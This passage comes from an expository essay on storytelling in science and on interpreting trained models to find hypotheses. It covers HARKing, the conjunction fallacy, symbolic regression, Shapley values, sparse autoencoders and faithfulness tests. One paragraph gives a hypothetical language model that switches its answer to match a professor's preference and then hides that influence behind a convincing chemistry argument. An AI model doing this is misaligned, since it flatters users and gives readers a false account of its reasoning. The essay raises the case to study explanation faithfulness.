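Ting and colleagues make a similar case for astronomy. They think a good narrative connects evidence from scattered sources, identifies what is surprising and guides further research. They doubt that current language models can do this well, because imitating scientific prose is easier than recognising which connections would advance understanding. They do not test this judgement, and they leave open whether the limitation will last.

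None of this shows that any particular story should be believed. *When do stories work?* (Gelman and Basbøll, 2014) proposes that researchers can learn from a story only if it is anomalous, meaning that existing models do not explain it well, and immutable, meaning that its details are established well enough to challenge a new model.

Gelman and Basbøll illustrate the second condition with a story that the organisational theorist Karl Weick told many times, about soldiers in the Alps who found their way back to camp with a map of the Pyrenees. Weick had copied it from a source he did not credit, and its details changed as people retold it. With no fixed version to check, people could use the story to support different and even contradictory lessons about management. Gelman and Basbøll contrast it with Robert Axelrod's account of soldiers who cooperated across the trenches in the First World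 War, which he used to support a game theory model. Axelrod described the events carefully and gave his sources, so Joanne Gowa could dispute his analysis using details from his own account and the works he cited.

The first condition looks odd to statisticians, who usually want typical cases rather than surprising ones. In *Storytelling and Scientific Understanding*, Gelman and Basbøll reply that a story is a way to explore what a hypothesis implies. A single well-documented exception can disprove a general claim, though it can't show how often the claim fails.

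Many anecdotes used to dispute a claim are not even exceptions to it. At a meeting about research funding, Gelman heard someone answer concerns about water pipes by saying that his uncle had smoked one all his life and lived to 90. Even if water pipes killed half of the people who smoked them, the other half would include many people like the uncle. The anecdote is compatible with water pipes being either dangerous or safe, so it can't help anyone decide which is true.

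### The dispute over storytelling in scientific papers

In *Storytelling*, a short column in *Nature Methods*, Krzywinski and Cairo (2013) advised scientists to design their figures as stories with a question, a conflict and a resolution. They told authors to leave out detail that does not advance the plot, and warned that inviting readers to draw their own conclusions is risky.

Their example is a graphic about cancer in the United States. It begins with the puzzle that more people are getting cancer but death rates are falling. Many readers will suppose that better treatment is responsible. The next panels show that deaths have fallen especially among men, mainly because of a drop in lung cancer. The last panels link this drop to smoking, which fell among men from 50% at its peak to 20% by 2010. The graphic is easy to follow, and readers can learn from its sequence to break an overall rate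 into its parts before explaining it. According to the text, new diagnostics and treatments are also responsible for part of the decline, but it does not give their share, which a reader would need in order to challenge the emphasis on smoking.

Katz (2013) objected in a letter to the same journal, *Against storytelling of scientific results*, arguing that great storytellers embellish and conceal, and that a scientist who imitates them will plot data in the most persuasive way rather than the most representative. Nearly all experiments in biology have several possible interpretations, but a paper built around one story makes the others hard to see. Results that do not fit the story may end up in a supplement, even though they are often the most important ones for anyone continuing the work.

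Katz was also concerned that storytelling can influence research before the paper is written. He reported that people in biology laboratories say it would be "a great story" if one molecule turned out to regulate another by some new mechanism. They may then choose experiments to suit the story, having decided in advance what they would like to find. He preferred authors to set out the evidence for and against several models. He still saw a place for stories about how a discovery came about, such as an unexpected result that led a laboratory in a new direction.

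A scientist's blog post, *Storytelling is dead, long live narrative* (2014), replies that experiments suit narrative because both are about cause, since experiments are meant to test whether one thing causes another. This is true, but it does not answer Katz's objection that storytelling hides competing explanations. An experiment may support one causal account without ruling out two or three others.

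Basbøll is closer to Katz on how to write papers, despite his work with Gelman on the value of stories. In a 2018 blog post for the London School of Economics, he grants that following a story's structure may help a writer spot weak arguments, but he distrusts stories as a way of conveying scientific ideas because they have so much power over people. The UK Research Integrity Office, an advisory body, makes a more practical criticism. Its *Resisting the siren song of storytelling in science* warns that authors who follow the advice to write up only results that relate to the conclusions may drop results that contradict them.

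Katz is right about selection, but most of the harm he describes comes from withholding information rather than from narrative itself. Authors can argue for one account, describe its rivals and publish the data that fit none of them. Selection matters even more when a machine does most of the analysis. Kosmos, an AI scientist, runs far more code than a reader of its few reports is likely to examine.

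A paper can also mislead readers about the order in which its authors had their ideas. *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) named the practice of presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if the researchers had held it from the start. The name stands for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr presents survey data suggesting that at least some forms of HARKing are common and that many researchers consider them inappropriate. In Meunier's terms, the research narrative is false even if the narrative of nature is true.

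The order matters because of chance. Suppose that a researcher tests 20 unrelated factors, none of which has any effect, and accepts a result when chance alone would produce one at least as strong 5% of the time. The probability that at least one factor passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The researcher had a 64% chance of finding something to report by luck. If the paper mentions only the successful factor and calls it the original hypothesis, readers will think the hypothesis passed a test it had only a 5% chance of passing by luck.

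Some researchers dispute that HARKing does much damage. *The Costs of HARKing* reviews twelve costs that Kerr proposed and argues that they are misconceived, lack evidence, have other causes or were proposed without accounting for the protection that peer review and public data provide. A philosophical paper, *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription*, works out when the practice makes findings more reliable and when it makes them less so.

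These replies are a persuasive defence of forming hypotheses after seeing data, which scientists do whenever a result puzzles them. For example, the chemists who studied high-pressure ammonia explained its structure only after a computer had found it. Concealing the search is harder to defend. Readers can use public data to discover that a factor is one of 20, but only if the data include the other 19 and somebody looks.

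### Why a richer story can seem more likely

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing and less probable at the same time. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, start from a basic law of probability, the conjunction rule. For any two claims *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*),

because every case in which both are true is also a case in which *A* is true. People often break this rule, and Tversky and Kahneman call the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

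Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example concerns an imaginary woman called Linda, who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, but 85% of respondents chose it, according to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011). They argue that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

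Some people may have understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. The mistake also becomes much less common when the question is about numbers of people rather than probabilities. But misreading can't explain every case. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post, describes an experiment with two separate groups. One estimated the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the probability of the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. Each group saw only one forecast, so nobody could have misread one by contrast with the other.

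Scientific narratives face the same arithmetic because they usually have several links. The explanation of the asthma pattern has at least five:

1. Hospitals knew which pneumonia patients had asthma.
2. They usually sent these patients to intensive care.
3. They sent other patients there less often.
4. Intensive care prevented deaths.
5. It prevented enough of them to outweigh the danger that asthma adds.

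Suppose a medical explanation has five links, each with a 90% chance of being true, and the links are independent. The probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A doctor who finds every link highly plausible may feel almost certain of the whole explanation, even though there is a 41% chance that at least one link is false. With ten such links, the probability that all are true falls to about 0.35.

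Links in real stories are seldom independent. If hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, for instance, they must have known about the asthma. If the links may be dependent, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. It can never exceed the probability of the least likely link.

"Something about their treatment protected them" is more probable than the full account, but it is also much harder to test, so scientists need not prefer the vaguer story. A checker can look up each detail of the full account in hospital records, and each one that is confirmed raises the probability of the whole. Treating details as evidence before anyone has checked them is a mistake. Gelman and Basbøll make the related point that more complex stories are more useful for criticising models.

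### Just-so stories and a test of one explanation

Critics call an evolutionary explanation a "just-so story" if it is easy to make up and nobody has checked it. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, which invents explanations of how the leopard got its spots and the elephant its trunk. Gould and Lewontin's classic criticism, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), argued that many of their colleagues broke an organism into separate traits and proposed a story for each about how natural selection had produced it. If a trait seemed less than ideal, they explained it as a compromise with some other need. This approach is hard to refute because it can count both perfect and imperfect traits as adaptations.

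Muurlink and McAllister give the example of a 1995 proposal by the anthropologist Chris Knight that menstruation evolved as a signal that women were sexually unavailable. He argued that women could in effect go on strike while men were away hunting, which assured the hunters that no rivals were taking their place. Muurlink and McAllister say that the idea cannot be tested independently, but also that a comparison with other mammals would have counted against it. These claims can't both be strictly true, since such a comparison would be a test. A fairer criticism is that the story circulated without the comparison that might have refuted it.

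Another story about menstruation did lead to tests. In 1993 the biologist Margie Profet proposed that menstruation protects the womb from microbes that arrive with sperm, by removing infected tissue. This sounds at least as plausible as many just-so stories, and it explains why the body would tolerate a regular loss of blood. It also makes measurable predictions, and the anthropologist Beverly Strassmann tested three of them, publishing her results in 1996. If Profet was right, the womb should contain more microbes before a period than after it. Women should menstruate most often at the times of life when they are most exposed to microbes. And among primates, females should bleed more heavily in species where they mate with more males.

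The evidence supported none of these predictions. Testing them required details the story had left out, such as when infections occur in the cycle and how primate species differ. The claim that menstruation defends against infection would have seemed just as convincing without those details.

Strassmann then proposed a different account. The lining of the womb uses a lot of energy while it is ready to receive an embryo. If no embryo implants, letting the lining break down and rebuilding it later takes less energy than keeping it ready all the time. On this account, bleeding is a side effect of having more tissue than the body can reabsorb.

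In the new story, energy use mattered more than microbe counts. Strassmann reported that the lining consumes nearly seven times less oxygen in its regressed state, and that women's overall metabolic rate is at least 7% lower, on average, in the first half of the cycle than in the second. She estimated that four cycles save nearly six days' worth of food.

These figures show that the saving is large enough to have mattered to women who were short of food, but not that natural selection favoured the cycle for that reason. The metabolic rate also reflects the effects of hormones on the rest of the body, so the lining accounts for only part of the difference. Comparing species could test this explanation further. If a mammal's lining took almost no energy to maintain and still broke down every cycle, saving energy would be a poor explanation for that species.

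## Getting a hypothesis out of a trained model

Profet's explanation of menstruation began as a person's idea, and the evidence came later. Scientists who have plenty of data but no promising idea can instead train a model to predict the phenomenon and then study the model, hoping that it has learned a pattern nobody has noticed.

Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, proposes using an interpretability method to find out what data the model relied on, which he calls the machine view. Scientists then work out why those data matter and compare the machine view with what their field already believes. Agreement gives them some reason to trust the model, and they can investigate any disagreement. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model was one such disagreement, and researchers traced it to the hospitals' use of intensive care.

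Mengaldo wants the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts in the field. He also assumes that the model is causal, and warns that scientists may otherwise waste effort trying to explain a spurious correlation. The pneumonia case suggests that this assumption is stricter than necessary, since people still learned something about the hospitals from a misleading association. They would have been mistaken only if they had taken the machine view itself as the discovery.

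### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression, which Vafa and colleagues used to look for a force law in their network's predictions, gives scientists the most detailed machine view. A popular program for it, PySR, works roughly as follows:

1. It builds many short random formulas from the input variables, constants and a list of operations that the user allows, such as addition, multiplication and cosine.
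2. It mutates the formulas, for instance by swapping one operation for another or adding a term, and it exchanges parts between pairs of formulas.
3. It measures the error of each new formula on the data, and its complexity, which is a weighted count of its variables, constants and operations.
4. It keeps the most accurate formula found so far at each level of complexity, and repeats the process from step 2.

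According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), PySR runs 40 separate populations of formulas by default, and users can add operations specific to their field. *GESR* (2026) reports that PySR also simplifies formulas algebraically, for example by merging constants. The result is a trade-off curve called the Pareto frontier. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines this curve as including a formula only if no other formula is both simpler and more accurate.

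Li, Ji and Zhang (2022), in *From Kepler to Newton: Explainable AI for Science* (a different paper from the one by Liu and colleagues), give a real example. They took 28 positions of Mars from Kepler's *Astronomia Nova*, mostly observed by Tycho Brahe between 1582 and 1595. With 25 of the positions, they trained a small neural network to predict the planet's distance from the Sun, *r*, from its angle, θ. They then sampled 1,000 points from the network's output and searched for a formula to match them. Their program used simulated annealing, a search by random changes to a formula, and did not breed a population as PySR does, but it produced the same kind of curve. This is part of it:

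| Size | Formula for *r* | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.533 − 0.101 cos θ | 0.038594 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.654 − 0.322 / (1.219 + θ²) | 0.031201 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 1.516 − 0.142 cos(θ + 0.542) | 0.004519 | 1.93 |
| 13 | 1.518 − 0.141 cos(0.979(θ + 0.544)) | 0.003003 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 1.520 / (1.006 + 0.0933 cos(θ + 0.545)) | 0.000136 | 3.09 |
| 16 | 1.520 / (1.006 + 0.0933 cos(1.0002θ + 0.545)) | 0.000133 | 0.01 |

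Distances and errors are in units of the average distance between the Earth and the Sun. The size counts one for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, two for a division and four for a cosine. The scores, calculated here from the published errors, follow a rule that *Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022) gives for PySR:

score = −Δ(log error) / Δ(size).

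The score is the drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added size, compared with the next smaller formula on the full curve. Going from size 13 to size 14 divides the error by 22, so the score is ln 22, or about 3.09. Going on to size 16 gains almost nothing.

Li, Ji and Zhang chose the formula of size 14 because accuracy rises most sharply at that size. It is the equation of an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is Kepler's first law. Its eccentricity, a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle, is 0.0927. Kepler calculated 0.0926, and the modern value is 0.0934.

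A different selection rule would have picked a different formula. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a PySR setting that discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the smallest error found, then picks the highest-scoring formula that remains. On the Mars curve, this rule would keep only the formulas of size 26 and 29, and pick the one of size 26. That formula has an extra term with no obvious physical meaning, which probably fits small errors in the observations or the network. PySR returns the whole curve, and as *Machine Learning-Based Analytical Expressions for Gray-Body Factors* (2025) points out, the user has to decide how much complexity to accept.

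Even a formula that stands out on the curve can be wrong. Li, Ji and Zhang also looked for a relation between Mars's distance and its angular speed, ω. Accuracy rose most sharply at a formula of size 4, ω² = 0.000298 / *r*³, which they interpreted as a rule that holds at every moment of the orbit. By Kepler's second law, however, *r*²ω stays constant along an orbit, so ω² is proportional to 1/*r*⁴. The quantity they took to be constant, *r*³ω², varies by about 20% between Mars's nearest and farthest points from the Sun. They then combined their formula with the expression for acceleration in a circular orbit and arrived at Newton's inverse-square law, which is correct for an ellipse even though both steps are exact only for a circle. The longest formula on their curve is closer to the truth, since it divides a constant by roughly *r*⁴, but it also contains a rapidly oscillating cosine.

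This mistake would be hard to spot without already knowing the physics. Symbolic regression also leaves the reader to work out what a formula means. Li, Ji and Zhang stress that the program handles variables only as symbols, and that Kepler's data did not include force, which Newton needed, so a person had to supply that concept.

Vinuesa and colleagues describe another approach, SINDy, for systems that change over time. The researcher draws up a library of candidate terms, and the algorithm looks for the fewest terms that account for the system's rate of change. The researcher can also require the equation to be consistent with known physics, such as conservation of energy. Variants of this method have produced new models of turbulence and plasmas. Noise is a problem when the equations involve changes in space as well as time, although it affects later versions much less.

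### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Many phenomena have no short formula, or none that a search will find. Feature attribution is less ambitious and only scores how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. The SHAP values that Kosmos computed for its solar cells, for example, rest on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

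Suppose that a model has *n* inputs, which make up the set *N*. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set *S* have their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In words, one adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in the output at the moment when *i* joins. With two inputs there are only two orders, so

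φ₁ = ½[*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})].

In an invented example, a model predicts the chance that a solar cell will perform well. A particular cell was made in air with a lot of moisture and a lot of solvent vapour:

| Inputs with their actual values | Average predicted chance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Humidity | 40% |
| Vapour | 45% |
| Both | 15% |

The Shapley value for humidity is ½(40 − 50) + ½(15 − 45) = −20 percentage points. For vapour it is ½(45 − 50) + ½(15 − 40) = −15 points. Shapley values always add up to the total change, which here is the drop of 35 points from 50% to 15%.

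Humidity alone lowers the predicted chance by 10 points and vapour alone by 5, so the other 20 of the 35 points come from the combination. The formula splits these 20 points equally between the two, but the resulting values don't show this. A second model, in which humidity always lowers the chance by 20 points and vapour always by 15, would have the same Shapley values for this cell. The difference matters to an engineer considering drying the air, because replacing this cell's humidity with the usual range would raise the predicted chance by 30 points in the first model and by 20 in the second. Researchers can calculate interactions separately, but an ordinary list of Shapley values does not include them.

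Exact values soon require a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with every input. The pneumonia model's 46 features would require about 70 trillion sets, so SHAP programs approximate the values. Vinuesa and colleagues report that gradient-based versions can handle hundreds of millions of points in a simulated flow. Engineers have used such values to find the structures that matter most in a turbulent flow, and then rewarded a control system for acting on those structures. They found this very effective. Engineers can use an attribution like this before anyone knows why those structures matter.

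A Shapley value gives the size and direction of an input's contribution to one prediction, but not the shape of the relationship or its cause, so a scientist who wants an explanation has more work to do. Whether Shapley values are faithful to the model depends partly on how the program fills in the inputs it leaves out during the calculation.

### A theorem about knots

The best-known success of attribution comes from mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) studied mathematical knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians classify knots by invariants, quantities that are the same for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of a certain curved space around the knot, and others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number. Davies and colleagues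 suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

The researchers computed invariants for large collections of knots, including about 1.7 million with up to 16 crossings, and trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry. On knots outside the training data, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2. This gave them confidence that the signature was related to the geometry.

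To see where to look, they used a simpler kind of attribution than Shapley values, called gradient saliency. For each input *x*ᵢ they calculated

*s*ᵢ = average over all examples of |∂*L* / ∂*x*ᵢ|,

where *L* is the network's error. A large value means that small changes in the input have a large effect on the error. Three numbers stood out. They were the real and imaginary parts of a quantity called the meridional translation, μ, and the longitudinal translation, λ, which together describe the shape of the space close to the knot. A new network with only these three inputs did as well as the original.

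The mathematicians then had to find out how the three numbers fitted together. They came up with a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. A linear model with the slope as its only input also reached 78%. Their first conjecture was that constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot *K* (the type they studied),

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂,

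where σ is the signature and vol the volume. Several large datasets supported it, but it was false. The researchers found counterexamples by constructing unusual knots from braids for the purpose of breaking it. They then brought in another of the inputs with a high saliency, the injectivity radius, and proved that some constant *c* satisfies

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) inj(*K*)⁻³

for every hyperbolic knot. Davies and colleagues describe this as one of the first results to connect the algebraic and geometric invariants of knots.

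Mengaldo's division of labour describes the case well. The attribution picked out three numbers, and people supplied the ratio, the slope and the proof. It also did not matter much whether the saliency scores described the network faithfully, because once the mathematicians had a proof, the theorem no longer depended on the network.

Few other sciences can prove a hypothesis that a model suggests. A biologist with a similar hint would need an experiment, which would usually support the hypothesis without proving it. Knots are also unusually convenient to study, because a computer can generate millions of them and calculate their invariants, and the data are free of the confounding that arises in medical records when hospitals treat some patients differently from others. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their method only works where researchers can generate large datasets and the pattern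 shows up in examples small enough to calculate.

In the same paper, attribution helped produce a proposed solution to a 40-year-old problem in representation theory, the study of linear symmetry. Davies and colleagues checked the proposal on about 3 million cases and found no exceptions, but did not prove it. Their first knot conjecture had also held up on several large datasets.

### Features inside protein and genome models

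Attribution is most useful when the inputs already mean something to a scientist, as the knot invariants did. A protein model's input is a string of amino acids, and ranking them individually may reveal little about a pattern spread across dozens of them. Researchers can instead train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find patterns in the model's internal activity.

Let *x* be the list of numbers in one layer of the larger model while it processes one amino acid. Each number is the activity of one artificial neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder translates *x* into a much longer list, *z*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

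*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ) (encoding)

*x̂* = *W*₍d₎*z* + *b*₍d₎ (decoding)

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α Σ|*z*ⱼ| (training)

The *W*s and *b*s are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction. The second part, the sparsity term, penalises activity in *z*, so that only a few of its entries, called features, are active at once. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

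To see what the sparsity term does, suppose *x* is (2, 2) and three features are available, pointing in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild *x* by giving the first two features a value of 2 each, with a sparsity penalty of 4α, or by giving the third a value of about 2.8, with a penalty of 2.8α. Training favours the second option. If the two neurons often fire together because of some property of the protein, the third feature may correspond to that property.

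*InterPLM* (2024) applies this method to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. It uses a small version with six layers of 320 neurons and expands each layer into 10,420 features. By its measures of interpretability, significantly more features than neurons matched recognisable biological concepts.

The autoencoder supplies features without names, so someone has to label them, and *InterPLM* shows that a large language model can do part of this automatically. One way to check a label is to compare the feature with what biologists have already recorded about proteins. A label can fit most of the places where a feature is active and still be too broad. Suppose a feature is active at 100 places in a set of proteins, and 90 of them are known to bind zinc, but the same proteins contain 1,000 known zinc-binding sites. The feature misses 91% of those sites, so it may really mark one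 family of proteins that happen to bind zinc. Some labels will also match by chance, because each layer has 10,420 features to compare with a long list of concepts, so a label needs testing on proteins that weren't used to choose it.

*InterPLM* also reports that changing the value of a feature at some amino acids changes the model's predictions at others in interpretable ways. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature. It is weaker evidence that the feature's label is correct, because a change that fits the label "binds zinc" might fit "belongs to this protein family" equally well.

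Labelled features can also suggest hypotheses. If a feature labelled with some property is active where the database doesn't record that property, the database may be incomplete, or the label may be wrong. *InterPLM* uses such cases to propose missing annotations. Only other evidence about the protein, such as a laboratory test, can show which explanation is right.

The developers of Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA from a wide range of organisms, have used sparse autoencoders similarly. They reported features that correspond to boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, elements of protein structure, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Biologists already knew about all of these. Finding them in a model that nobody had trained to label them makes the method more credible, but recognising a known concept is easier than establishing that an unfamiliar feature corresponds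 to anything real.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a concept that has no name. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that strong players might not know, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

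They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. AlphaZero considers many continuations of a game before it moves, so they could compare the activity for a continuation that it preferred, *x*⁺, with the activity for a worse one, *x*⁻. They then searched for a vector *v* with as few important entries as possible that satisfied

*v* · *x*⁺ ≥ *v* · *x*⁻

across the comparisons. This is a convex optimisation problem, a type that computers can solve reliably. To discard useless candidates, they checked whether they could teach each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero, and whether it went beyond what they could find in human games.

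In the human study, four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four did better in the final phase than in the first.

The final positions were new, so the grandmasters could not have remembered the answers, but the study was small. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the phases, each phase had only 12 to 16, and two more correct answers would raise a player's score by at least 12 percentage points. All four players received the teaching, so without an untaught comparison group it is unclear how much they would have improved through practice alone. They may also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero's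 solutions tend to be surprising.

The study left nearly all of Mengaldo's second task to the grandmasters. They saw positions and good moves, but no written explanation of the idea behind them. Choosing the right move in a new position suggests that a player can extend the idea, which is part of understanding it. Explaining the idea to another player, or saying when it would fail, would be stronger evidence. Any mathematician who can follow the proof can learn the knot theorem, but whatever the four grandmasters learned would be hard to pass on until somebody put it into words.

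### Theories that are readable from the start

Each of these methods starts with a model that nobody designed to be read. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes building a system, called Scientist AI, that would state its theories openly. Scientist AI is meant mainly as a safer alternative to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and would explain observations without trying to act on the world. The paper presents a research plan and reports no results from a working system.

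Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. The system would weigh the theories by Bayes' rule,

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

The first term on the right would favour short theories, much as the description length principle does, and the second would favour theories that explain the data well. The system would keep several plausible theories, and its answers would reflect the disagreement between them. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to consist of many causal links, each with only a few variables, written in mathematics or ordinary language. A user could ask for more detail about any step.

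If this worked, the system would propose a reason itself, so scientists would not have to reconstruct one from a list of important inputs. Mengaldo's scheme leaves some room for this, since it allows language models to help experts interpret the machine view. Existing language models can produce explanations, but Bengio and colleagues object that these models do not separate what they have learned into well-specified causes and effects, so the written explanation may not be the basis for the prediction.

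Scientist AI would only partly solve that problem. Its inference machine would be a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the network's quick answers would generally remain uninterpretable, even though they would often be the more precise ones. They compare it to a physicist who knows the laws of fluid motion but judges how water will flow by an intuition that is hard to put into words. They also note that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large network. A scientist could therefore read the theory and still be unable to tell whether a particular answer followed from it.

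Bengio and colleagues claim that their approach could be much more interpretable than a single large network while predicting at least as well. The history of physics gives this some support, because a few short equations account for an enormous range of observations. The Go example is less helpful, since people gave the program the rules, and Bengio and colleagues themselves say that systems that have to learn their world model from data have generally been less successful than those given one. A short theory also may not exist for every phenomenon, LeCun's piles of sand being one possible example. Even a short theory can introduce hidden variables that correspond to nothing scientists recognise.

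For such cases, Bengio and colleagues allow the system to propose a specialised machine-learning predictor as part of a theory, but only as a last resort. A scientist who received one would have to use attribution or a sparse autoencoder to work out what it had learned.

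## Explanations that sound right and explanations that are right

Attribution scores and labelled features, like the readable theories of Scientist AI, are simplified accounts that may not match how a model reaches its answers. A reader can usually judge whether such an account makes sense, but checking whether it is correct takes further tests.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations vary in how faithful they are to the model and in how plausible, or convincing, they are to a reader. Unlike faithfulness, plausibility depends on what the reader already believes, so an explanation can have either one without the other.

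The linear formula for school grades is both faithful and plausible. It is faithful because it is the whole model, and plausible because few people would be surprised that pupils who do well in Portuguese also tend to do well in mathematics. The asthma score in the pneumonia model is faithful but implausible to a doctor.

An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a language model answers A to a chemistry question, but switches to B when someone adds that a professor favours B. If the model then justifies B with an argument about chemical bonds, a reader will probably find the argument convincing, even though it omits the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

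Some explanations are neither faithful nor plausible. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that one version of SHAP, which fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones, can give a high score to an input that has nothing to do with the prediction. For example, a model might predict crop yields from rainfall alone, while the dataset also lists each weather station's serial number. If the serial number happens to determine the rainfall exactly, this version of SHAP gives half the credit to each. That explanation is unfaithful because the model does not use serial numbers, and an agronomist would find it implausible that they affect crops.

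Plausible but unfaithful explanations are the hardest to catch, because nothing about them prompts a reader to check. A researcher who tries several methods and keeps the explanation that makes the most sense may be choosing the most plausible one, whether or not it is faithful.

### When the explanation is right and the model is wrong

Even a faithful explanation can mislead a scientist if the model is wrong about the world. The University of Bonn's *AI in the natural sciences* (2025) illustrates this with a program that recognises cars in photographs. If the program relies on the antenna, an explanation that points to the antenna is faithful. The program may do well on photographs of cars and still mistake a radio for a car. People who know cars would see the problem, but an alien who had never seen a car would not. Scientists who use AI to look for unknown patterns are often in the alien's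 position.

The example accompanies a warning from the computational chemist Jürgen Bajorath about models that suggest new drug molecules. When an explanation shows that a model relied on a particular part of a molecule, chemists may conclude that this part causes the desired biological effect. Bajorath objects that the models respond to any feature that distinguishes one group of molecules from another, whether or not it matters chemically. To find out whether the part matters, chemists usually have to make and test the molecule, along with others that contain the same part. He also makes the sweeping claim that current models "understand essentially nothing about chemistry", but his warning does not depend on it, because a model that had learned some chemistry could still exploit an accidental correlation.

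Because these experiments are slow and expensive, Bajorath recommends first asking whether the feature could plausibly produce the effect. This is a sensible way to choose experiments, though it may lead chemists to miss a real but surprising discovery. The answer is a judgement about chemistry, so it cannot show whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

### Three tests of faithfulness

Researchers rarely have a correct explanation of a model to compare with the one they want to test, so they change something and check whether the explanation holds up.

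In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a test for saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model. A researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and produces the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks much the same, it cannot have shown what the model had learned. A method that only traced the outlines of objects would fail, even though its heatmaps might convince people, who also look at objects. Passing is weaker evidence, since an explanation can depend on the weights and still describe them wrongly. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, cite this work when they caution scientists against taking heatmaps at face value.

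Researchers can also remove the features an explanation identifies as important and see whether the model gets worse. They might black out the highlighted pixels, for example, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from blacking out random pixels. The result can be ambiguous. Accuracy may fall only because the model was never trained on images with black patches, and retraining it on such images produces a different model. Accuracy may also stay the same when the model does use the removed feature, if another feature carries the same information.

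Removing information has worked well in particle physics. Boge and Mosig describe networks that learned to separate signals from background data. In one study, physicists added quantities calculated from known laws, and the network hardly improved. In another, they removed information about such quantities from the data, and the network's performance collapsed. Together, the results suggest that the networks had learned to calculate the quantities without being given them, although they do not show how.

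For many users, the most important test of an explanation is whether it lets them predict what the model will do with new inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks, chose 20 examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then checked whether they could use attribution scores to tell if raising a feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and if the feature affected the output much at all.

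SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference example to the actual one. Simpler methods that measure how the model's output responds to small changes in the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

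Oh cites a 2024 study in which many popular methods gave unstable explanations. Oh also cites proofs from 2024 and 2025 that, for most non-trivial models, no practical amount of computation is guaranteed to find an explanation that is readable and exactly matches the model's predictions. Researchers may still find a good approximation for a particular model, but they have to test it in each case.

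### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that results like theirs are no accident. Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2024, covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Let *p* be the model, *x* the case of interest and φⱼ the score of input *j*. A method is complete if the scores always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data:

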